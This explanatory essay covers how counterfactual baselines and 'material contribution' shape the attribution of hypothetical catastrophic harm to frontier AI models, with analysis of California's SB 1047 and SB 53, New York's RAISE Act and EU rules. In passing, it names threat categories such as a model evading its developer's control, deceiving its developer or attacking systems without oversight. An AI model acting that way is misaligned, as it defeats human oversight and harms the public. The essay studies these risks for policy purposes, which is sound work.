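# Counterfactual baselines and "material contribution" in attributing hypothetical harm to an AI model

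## Why the harm a model might do is measured against a comparison

Before companies release a new large AI model, they usually assess whether someone could use it to kill many people or do damage on a similar scale. Because the harm has not happened, the assessors work from scenarios, which are imagined courses of events in which a person uses the model to cause harm. For example, a man with some laboratory training might want its help in making a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described in 2025 how developers build scenarios. They may start from a catastrophe and ask how a model could contribute to it, or start from the model's abilities and ask what harm they might make possible. A finished scenario sets out the attacker's tasks, the model's abilities that would help with them, and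 the other tools the attacker would use.

Harm is hard to attribute to a model when the attacker also had other tools. Suppose the scenario ends in mass casualties, and the attacker got useful answers from the model at several points. He could also use a library and a search engine, and some of the model's answers were in a textbook. The assessor has to decide how much of the harm to count against the model.

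Assessors usually compare how far an attacker would get with the model to how far the same attacker would get without it, and attribute only the difference to the model. The *counterfactual baseline* is the set of tools and information that the assessor assumes the attacker would have without the model. *Uplift* is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what the baseline allows. *Marginal risk* is the risk that the model adds to what already exists under a stated baseline.

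*Absolute risk* is the total risk of harm through the model, without subtracting the harm that other sources would allow. Other industries often set limits on totals of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit makes no allowance for crashes that other makers' aircraft would have had anyway.

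### The arithmetic of uplift

With P for probability, the definition becomes a subtraction:

uplift = P(harm, actor with the model) − P(harm, actor with the baseline)

The actor and his goal stay the same on both sides. Only the tools change.

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker who has search engines and textbooks has a 2% chance of success. If he also has the older AI models that are already public, his chance is 3%. With a new model, A, it is 5%. Another company then releases model B, which is exactly as useful to him as A, and having both gives him nothing extra.

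| What the attacker has without A | Chance without A | Chance with A | A adds | A multiplies his chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 2.5 |
| Older public models as well | 3% | 5% | 2 points | 1.67 |
| Model B as well | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 1 |

Model A and the danger from an attacker who has it are the same in every row. The result ranges from 3 percentage points to zero, depending only on the baseline.

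The last two columns are rival ways to report the same comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it has no units, so researchers can compare a test scored in accuracy with one scored in speed. When the unaided person has no chance of success, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues prefer the absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The absolute increase is the better measure for deciding how much harm is at stake. An attacker whose chance rises from 0.002% to 0.005% also gets a ratio of 2.5, and the ratio is infinite whether the model raises his chance from zero to 5% or from zero to one in a million.

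Marginal risk depends not only on the uplift for each attacker but also on how many people try and how much damage they do. Suppose ten people a year make the attempt and each success kills 1,000. If each has a 2% chance of success using search engines and textbooks, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. If model A raises that chance to 5%, the expected toll is 500, so the marginal risk is 300 deaths a year. If A also leads two more people to try by making an attack look feasible, the expected toll becomes 600 and the marginal risk 400, although the uplift for each attacker is still 3 percentage points.

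*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure for such estimates. Analysts first quantify the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how far a model with given test scores would shift each factor, and a simulation draws repeatedly from their answers to produce a range for the total risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), some estimates put a factor below its baseline, on the reasoning that an AI tool can hinder an attacker. For a similar reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

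### What can serve as the baseline

Assessors have at least six candidates.

- No tools at all. The attacker works from what he already knows. Vaccaro and colleagues reject this for experiments and let the people without AI use search engines and documentation, since otherwise the test would understate what people can do unaided.
- The tools that existed before modern AI: search engines, textbooks, ordinary software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give internet access without AI as their example of a baseline for an uplift study.
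- The models of a fixed date, such as everything public in 2023.
- The developer's own previous model. The company has both models to hand, which makes this an easy comparison to run, but it measures only the latest step.
- Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that nobody can close such a model again after its release, so an assessor can safely assume that an attacker will still have it next year.
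- A competitor's model that people reach through the competitor's own service. This is a shakier thing to assume, because the competitor can block users or tighten its safeguards.

A fixed baseline consists of the tools and models available on a set date. A moving baseline includes whatever other models are available at the time of the assessment, so a later release can change the result for a model that hasn't changed. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the two main options "pre-AI" and "post-AI", and find that developers are inconsistent in their safety policies about which one they mean. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the existing AI systems in a "post-AI" baseline should include the company's own or only those of its competitors. If a company includes its own earlier models, it subtracts risk it created from the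 risk attributed to the new model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these varying baselines with the practice in mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge a system against a stable baseline.

### How the idea entered AI policy

Marginal risk became a standard term during an argument about open-weight models. In 2023, researchers and officials were debating whether developers should publish the weights of capable models, which they cannot monitor or recall afterwards. Gopal and colleagues at MIT had reported that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens able to cause a pandemic. Critics replied that the same information was on the public internet. In a plain-language summary, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) later called the MIT study a cautionary tale about leaving web search out of the comparison.

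Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, had already written that marginal risk was "the critical question", and that evidence about it was quite limited. Two months later much of the same group, now twenty-five authors from universities, non-profits and companies (Meta and Hugging Face among them), turned the question into a method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. A foundation model, in their title, is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. They adapted their six steps from threat modelling in computer security, and one of their two worked examples is sexual imagery that someone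 fakes of a real person without consent:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot built on older techniques had turned out more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
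3. Describe the defences that exist already. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They do. A user can train an image model further until it depicts one particular person, and people with no special skill can then use the result. There were real victims by the time the paper appeared.
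5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. The models run on a phone or a laptop, which makes stopping their spread hopeless, though platforms and police can still go after the images and the specially adapted models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In this case the analysis assumes that misuse of models already released will continue, whatever safeguards later ones have.

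Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this risk but added little to the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, which are programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and defenders could use the new models too. The researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated the search with an open model. They said their February 2024 finding assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence as models improved, so it may not hold for later models.

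Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They noted that these studies might be sound but did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk. That doesn't mean the increase was small. If nobody has measured the baseline, the marginal risk is unknown, and treating "no evidence of marginal risk" as "no marginal risk" assumes that the burden of proof falls on those who claim there is a risk. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

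The idea still spread quickly. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, adopted it in a July 2024 report on open weights, which included closed models and smaller models among the baselines. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged this way. Developers meanwhile applied the same test to closed models. The Frontier Model Forum lists heightened marginal risk among the features that make a danger suitable for a company's safety framework, meaning that the model must be more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". California has since put a comparison into SB 53, its frontier AI statute.

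In November 2026 Tse and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, proposed using the same logic to decide how thoroughly to test open-weight models. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation, with outside auditors, while one well below them would get a lighter check. Tse and colleagues concede that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

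### The case for comparing

A microbiology textbook, a search engine and a university course each raise some attacker's chance of success. An assessor who counts absolute risk, without subtracting the risk that would exist anyway, has to attribute the same deaths to all of them. In the example, the attacker has a 2% chance before he opens model A. Those two percentage points would exist if nobody had built A, so it makes little sense to blame A for them. Koessler and colleagues accept as a minimum condition that a risk threshold should count a harm only if it would not have occurred without the model. They would narrow the count further, because a vast number of activities contribute a little to some harm somewhere.

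The comparison also matches the developer's decision, which is whether to release A, restrict it or withhold it. Withholding A lowers the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 2%, or to 3% if older models are available, but no decision about A can lower it to zero. The developer would therefore give up whatever good the model would do for a reduction of only two or three percentage points. Where most of the risk exists without the model, working on other defenses may achieve more. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

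Comparison also has a practical advantage, which is that differences are easier to estimate than totals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, with little evidence for estimating their probability, while a comparison can be informative even when both probabilities are uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar problem in organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system, where often nobody knows the true error rate of the old process, let alone the new one. Comparison suits this case better than it suits misuse, though, because the old process stops when the new one starts, whereas an attacker who gets a model can still use a search engine.

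How much the comparison helps depends on the kind of mistake the assessor makes. If the estimates of 2% and 5% are both double the true chances, the ratio is still 2.5, but the true difference is 1.5 points rather than 3. If both estimates are one point too high, the difference is still 3 points, but the true ratio is 4. Not knowing how many attackers there are, or how many people a successful attack would kill, leads to the first kind of mistake because it scales both estimates by the same factor. The error cancels out of the ratio but remains in the difference, which is the figure Koessler and colleagues want for decisions. An assessor who wants to know how many deaths a release would add therefore still needs a rough idea of the total.

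The comparison makes no difference for some risks. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks. They distinguish these from risks that AI would create, such as a system that escapes human control. The baseline without AI is zero for risks of this second kind, so marginal and absolute risk are equal.

The argument from blame is strongest when the baseline consists of search engines and textbooks, which exist regardless of what AI developers do. It is weaker when the baseline includes model B, because B's developer can make the same argument by pointing to A.

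## What SB 1047 and SB 53 count and leave out

California's legislators have twice had to choose a baseline, both times in a bill by Senator Wiener. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a narrower bill, followed a year later. It requires developers to disclose how they handle such risks and has been in force since January 2026. Both bills have a *public-information exclusion*, which leaves out harm from information that a person could have found elsewhere. The exclusions differ on what counts as elsewhere, especially on whether another AI model does.

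### From "significantly more difficult" to "materially enabled"

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which the March 2024 draft defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any others likely to perform about as well. Developers had to determine whether their models had a "hazardous capability", a term whose definition included a counterfactual comparison. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the draft, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a capability was hazardous if someone could use it to cause one of several harms, and if causing that harm would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting by itself in ways that would be criminal for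 a human, and threats of similar severity.

The draft set an uplift test with a threshold, though it measured difficulty rather than probability and left "significantly" undefined. A model that cut an attacker's work from three years to three months would presumably have met the test, while one that saved a weekend would not. The baseline was a world with no covered model, so a developer could not defend its model by pointing to a competitor's equally large one.

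The 5 June draft, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), changed this baseline in two ways. First, Wiener dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so a smaller or cheaper model that performed just as well was no longer covered and became something the attacker could use instead. Second, the comparison now excluded only covered models without a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability. This was circular, because whether a capability was hazardous depended on which models were exempt, and a model had to lack hazardous capabilities to be exempt. A developer could avoid the circularity by claiming the exemption for a model no more capable than a smaller one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities".

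In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for the next hearing, on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that the comparison might exempt an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could as easily have used a knife. The same objection applies to damage on the $500 million scale that the bill addressed. If a model broke into a power grid by itself, its developer could have argued that a team of human hackers could have done the same. Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had only meant to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee's amendments therefore removed the comparison from the main definition and added an exclusion for information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

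By August, the main definition covered any critical harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a derivative of one, such as a fine-tuned copy. "Materially" was new since June, and the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), does not define it. The public-information exclusion now applied to harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or derivative. The definition also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, including other models, if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. Finally, it excluded harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled.

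The March draft of SB 1047 counted a harm only if it would have been much harder to cause without a covered model. The August text applied a comparison only to harm from information, which it excluded if the information was publicly available elsewhere. Harm from a model acting by itself was not excluded, even if people could have done the same thing. The change probably also shifted who had to provide the proof. Someone had to show the added difficulty under the draft, while a developer that wanted the exclusion under the final text would have had to find the public source.

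### The dispute over "publicly accessible"

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its own amendment imperfect. The amendment would in effect give AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that largely shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not address online information that originally came from another advanced AI. Wiener promised to keep working on the language.

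SB 1047's final wording only partly answers the complaint about other AIs, and SB 53 has the same gap. Under SB 1047, a developer could not have cited what another covered model would tell its users. But a user might copy that model's answer onto a public forum. If the forum counts as the "source", the information is now public, and every answer posted this way widens the exclusion. If the source is whatever first produced the text, the exclusion doesn't apply, but an assessor then has to find out who or what wrote each anonymous post, which is often impossible.

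The phrase "by an ordinary person" is even harder to interpret. It can refer to whatever someone without training can obtain, or only to what that person can also understand and use. Anyone can download an open-access virology paper, but few people can follow it. On the first reading, the exclusion covers nearly everything that scientists have published. On the second, it covers little beyond popular websites and simple manuals, so most technical help from a model counts. "Reasonably" also leaves unclear whether material is accessible if it is paywalled, in a foreign language or in books that only a few libraries own.

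The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) told journalists that the bill excluded harm from AI outputs if the information was "already publicly available". This wording omits the bill's reference to an ordinary person. It also replaces "otherwise" with "already", which suggests a comparison with what was public before the model's release, though the bill set no such date. In a comment thread under *Guide to SB 1047*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wanted a far more generous baseline. The reader argued that language models should be free to write computer viruses because some humans already can, but not to design a new biological virus from scratch, because human experts can't. The exclusion, which the thread quotes, was much narrower than this. It depended on what information an ordinary person could find, which doesn't include a skilled programmer's abilities.

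### The main definition and the exclusions in SB 53

The veto ended the argument over SB 1047's wording without settling it, and Wiener changed the wording again in his 2025 bill, SB 53. The central term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the enacted text, under which a scenario must pass the tests in three clauses to count as a catastrophic risk.

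1. The main definition. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster in a single incident. A disaster means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways: it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.
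2. The public-information exclusion. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the model outputs and that is publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Elsewhere means "a source other than a foundation model".
3. The exclusion for other software. Harm by a frontier model in combination with other software doesn't count if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

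The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which has nothing to do with baselines.

SB 53's main definition covers only certain kinds of model behaviour, which rules out many cases before any counterfactual comparison. Suppose a model guides a human hacker step by step through an attack on a power grid. SB 1047 would have counted "precise instructions" for such an attack. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes this case even if the hacker could not have learned any of it elsewhere. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack.

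The test for the software exclusion also changed, from whether the covered model added to the other software's ability to do harm (SB 1047) to whether the model contributed to the harm itself (SB 53). Suppose an agent built on a frontier model runs an ordinary ransomware kit (a program that locks up a victim's files for money) against hospitals that it picks by itself. The agent doesn't change what the kit can do, so the model's developer could at least have argued for the exclusion under SB 1047. That argument is much weaker under SB 53, because the agent contributes to the harm by picking the hospitals and running the attacks.

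### How the exclusions entered SB 53

The two exclusions were added to SB 53 late. In July 2025 the bill already had the words "materially contribute", with a threshold of 100 people instead of 50, but the definition in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing of 16 July, has no exclusions. The committee's list of amendments that month didn't include any either. Both exclusions were in the version of 5 September, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary of the bill, describes the public-information exclusion as part of the new amendments.

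SB 53 had changed so much on the Assembly floor that it had to go back to committee on 11 September, as the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing. The Assembly passed it on 12 September, the Senate agreed on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Legislators and outside groups therefore had about a week with the final wording, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

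The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025), lists the public-information exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee paraphrased the clause as covering information in "substantially the same form" as a publicly available source, which is stricter than the clause's own "similar". A court that gave weight to the paraphrase would exclude copies and close rewordings, but probably not much more.

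After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of experts how to regulate frontier models. The group recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, with "prior technologies" such as search engines as the baseline. The committee wrote that the bill defined catastrophic risk "to that end", and explained that each kind of behaviour on the list would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models arrived. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model could combine that information and guide the user in making a previously unknown pathogen. The same passage appears in the July analysis, which was written before the exclusions existed.

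### Which other sources count

The exclusion in SB 1047's final text ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as alternative sources, while SB 53's exclusion rules out every foundation model, whatever its size. The table shows which sources a developer could point to under each wording.

| Where else the attacker could get the help | SB 1047, March 2024 draft | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
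|---|---|---|---|
| A website or textbook | Yes | Yes, if an ordinary person can reasonably get it | Yes, if the form is substantially similar |
| A smaller, weaker general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | No |
| A smaller general-purpose model that performs just as well | No | Yes | No |
| A competitor's model of the same size | No | No | No |
| A public AI tool built for one narrow task | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the form is substantially similar |

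The smaller models matter more than the table might suggest. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had been trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power SB 1047 required for coverage. Every public model then in existence, including GPT-4, was therefore a possible alternative source under the final text. The baseline would also have changed over time, because models below the threshold would have improved as developers learned to get more from the same computing power. As computing got cheaper, some models above 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million and would not have been covered. Any of these models could then have made public the same information that a covered model gave out.

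The exclusion looks odd in light of Newsom's veto message, in which he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 targeted, or more so. The bill's duties would not have applied to such a model, and if it gave out a piece of information, the exclusion would also have excused larger models that gave out the same information.

SB 53 closes that route. If another company releases a model that gives the same unpublished advice, the advice still has no source "other than a foundation model", so the exclusion still doesn't apply. This baseline is close to a fixed one from before modern AI, but it grows as new websites and books appear, some of them containing material from AI. It also includes narrow AI tools, because a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, is hardly "designed for generality of output", which is part of the Act's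 definition of a foundation model.

Neither bill subtracts the baseline risk, whereas an assessment of marginal risk would subtract the attacker's 2% chance without model A from his 5% chance with it. California's exclusion applies only to information. If A repeats what is on a public website, the risk from that information isn't counted, even if A found it in seconds and a search would have taken the attacker weeks. If A supplies a decisive step that nobody has published, the exclusion doesn't cover that step, and the 2% baseline isn't subtracted. Most plots would need both published and unpublished information, and SB 53 has no rule for dividing the harm between them.

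### Whether "materially" brings the comparison back

Suppose that models A and B would both give an attacker the same unpublished help, and he uses A. The public-information exclusion does not protect A's developer, because the only other source of that help is a foundation model. The developer might still argue, under the main definition, that releasing A did not "materially contribute" to the deaths, because without A the attacker would have used B and killed the same people. SB 53 does not define "materially."

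The committee's account of the bill gives this argument some support. In July, when there were no exclusions, the committee presented the definition as a way to capture marginal risk. So any comparison in the July text had to be in the main definition, either in "materially contribute" or in the list of model behaviour.

But the committee had in mind a comparison with search engines and other earlier technology. That would not help A's developer, who needs a baseline that includes B. The committee also explained the point by referring to the list. By that explanation, legislators completed the comparison when they chose what to list, and nobody has to repeat it for each model.

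The ordinary meaning of "contribute" also counts against the developer. Three people who push a stalled car all contribute to moving it, even if two would have been enough. The structure of SB 53 supports the same reading. If "materially contribute" already left out whatever an attacker could get from another model, the words "other than a foundation model" would have no effect, because developers could still point to the other model under the main definition. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. That argument is weaker here because SB 53 already seems to contain a redundancy. Its software exclusion removes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, which the main definition seems to leave out already.

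The software exclusion gives one hint about what "materially" means. It covers harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" to which the model did not materially contribute. A model can therefore be among the causes of a harm without materially contributing to it, so "materially" sets some minimum on the size of its part. The clause does not specify whether to measure that size against what other tools would have done. On balance, the better reading is that a competitor's equally helpful model does not excuse A, but a developer could disagree in good faith.

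### Four cases

The wording is easiest to judge when applied to particular kinds of help. In the weapons cases, the rest of SB 53's main definition is assumed to be met, so only the comparison is in doubt.

| What the model does | SB 1047, March 2024 draft | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a recipe from a public website | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Combines scattered public papers into one plan | Depends on how hard that is to do by hand | Unclear | Probably counts |
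| Works out why the user's own experiment failed | Counts if he would otherwise be stuck | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Carries out an attack by itself | Left out if people could do it about as easily | Counts | Counts |

The exclusions are meant for cases where a model copies a published recipe, and they are hard to apply to such cases only when the source is obscure. If the recipe is in a thesis that one university library will show to any visitor, SB 1047 would have required asking whether an ordinary person could reasonably get it. SB 53 has neither "ordinary person" nor "reasonably", so the thesis may well count as "publicly accessible". If it does, SB 53 excludes the risk, and so leaves out more here than SB 1047 would have. A model can also add information by choosing among public recipes. If a website lists forty and only one works, a model that picks the right one has supplied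 something that isn't on the website.

When a model combines thirty scattered papers into a plan, the facts are all public but the plan is not. Under SB 1047's final text, a developer could have argued that "the information" means the facts, which an ordinary person could download. An opponent could have replied that it means the plan, or that an ordinary person would not have known which papers to look for. SB 53's phrase "in a substantially similar form" favours the opponent, since thirty papers are not similar in form to a page of instructions. The committee's contrast between a search engine and a model that synthesises what it finds also supports the opponent, but the committee's example ends in a previously unknown pathogen, which goes well beyond combining papers. Plain-language rewriting is less clear. If a model turns one public paper into steps that a beginner can follow, the facts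 are unchanged but the reader can do far more with them. Whether the form is still "substantially similar" may depend on whether a court looks at the content or at its use.

When a user asks a model for help with troubleshooting, he describes what he did and what went wrong, and the model tells him which step to change. No public document contains that answer, because it depends on details that only he has. A developer might reply that a laboratory manual gives the same advice in general terms. That might be true for a very common mistake, where the model gives every user the same advice, such as to check the temperature. The reply is weaker when the advice depends more on the user's particular failure. Under the March draft, the outcome would also have depended on who the user was. A trained biologist might have found the fault without help, in which case the harm would not have been significantly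 more difficult for him to cause without the model.

The early draft and the later texts differ most clearly on the agent. Both later exclusions apply to information that a model outputs, and the harm here comes from what the agent does. A developer might argue that an agent's commands to a computer are also text output and that each one is in some public manual, but on that reading the exclusion would cover nearly any cyberattack, and SB 53's clause on unsupervised attacks would cover almost nothing. An agent also runs other people's software most of the time, so the software exclusion could be raised too, but an agent that chooses the target and runs the tools has contributed to the harm on almost any reading.

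### What depends on the definition

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If a model caused death or damage, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of its training computation, and 30% for a repeat offence.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must assess, publish and report, but it doesn't make them pay the victims of an attack. A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework describing how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic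 risk from internal use of its models. The definition also limits whistleblower protection, part of which applies only to dangers that result from a catastrophic risk.

The Act leaves the testing thresholds to the company, so a developer can measure its models against rival ones and still have a framework. But the Act also bars frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Suppose a company announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, reasoning that a competitor's model gives out the same unpublished instructions. If the competitor's model doesn't count under the Act, the announcement is wrong. The company could argue that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence might succeed, since the Act doesn't define "materially". The Attorney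 General enforces the Act, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote, the September amendments had cut that from $10 million.

The same definition also affects what a developer must report after a disaster. The developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Two kinds of incident depend on the definition: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model also count if they result in death or injury, whether or not the definition is met. If sixty people died in an attack that used instructions from a model, the developer would have about two weeks to decide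 whether the instructions were public in a similar form. If it concluded that they were, it would not have to report the attack as harm from a catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office does not have to review their reports.

The Office's first annual report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027. It will cover incidents the Office has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregated form, so a case that a developer did not report because of an exclusion would appear only if someone else reported it and the Office reviewed it. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This task does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the exclusions and the undefined term "materially".

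## Comparison clauses in New York, European and proposed federal rules

New York's legislators copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and the sponsors of a bill in Congress borrowed most of it. The European Union's rules also include comparisons between models, but those comparisons determine how much outside testing and security a model needs.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

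The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used SB 1047's causal wording. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage, "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The bill did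 not exclude harm enabled by publicly available information, so harm could have counted even if the model had only repeated a recipe from a public website.

Developers had a different protection. If a human attacker inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only under three conditions:

1. The developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm", a phrase from tort law.
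2. The attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

The third condition is a counterfactual test that varies the developer's precautions and leaves the attacker's other tools unchanged. A competitor's model might still affect the result. Suppose models A and B would give an attacker the same help, and he uses A. Better safeguards on A would have prevented his "conduct" if that means his misuse of A, but not if it means the whole attack, because he would have turned to B.

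The amendment replaced all of this with SB 53's "materially contribute", its thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and its exclusions, so a developer can't cite another foundation model as the public source (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's, with a few important differences. The amendment also dropped a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in California, the definition now mainly determines what developers disclose.

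New York gives developers less time to apply the exclusion. They must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A developer that learns an attacker used its model's instructions may reach that point before it has finished looking for a public source. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules to implement the Act, which could clarify "materially" or "publicly accessible", terms that California has left undefined.

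Both versions preserve a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A developer could name a competitor's model, but the clause doesn't determine whether the argument should succeed. The amended Act penalizes such things as missing reports and false statements, which another party's responsibility for an attack would rarely excuse.

### How the European Code treats risk

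The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's web page for the Code, *GPAI code of practice*.

Under the AI Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as models improve. If an equally capable model B is released, model A still matches the most advanced models and stays within the definition, even though its marginal risk over B is zero.

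*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to develop scenarios for these risks, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and proceed only if they find the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable. The procedure doesn't require them to subtract what an attacker could do without the model. The risks they must consider include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want weapons of mass destruction, but the Code doesn't specify the baseline from which to measure the reduction.

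### Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model

A company can avoid some of the Code's outside scrutiny by showing, through a six-step comparison, that a new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model".

1. The company chooses a reference model. This model must either have reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received a report on it.
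2. The company confirms that it knows enough about the reference model. The Code presumes this for the company's own models. It also presumes it for any model on which the company has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
3. The company confirms that it has no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
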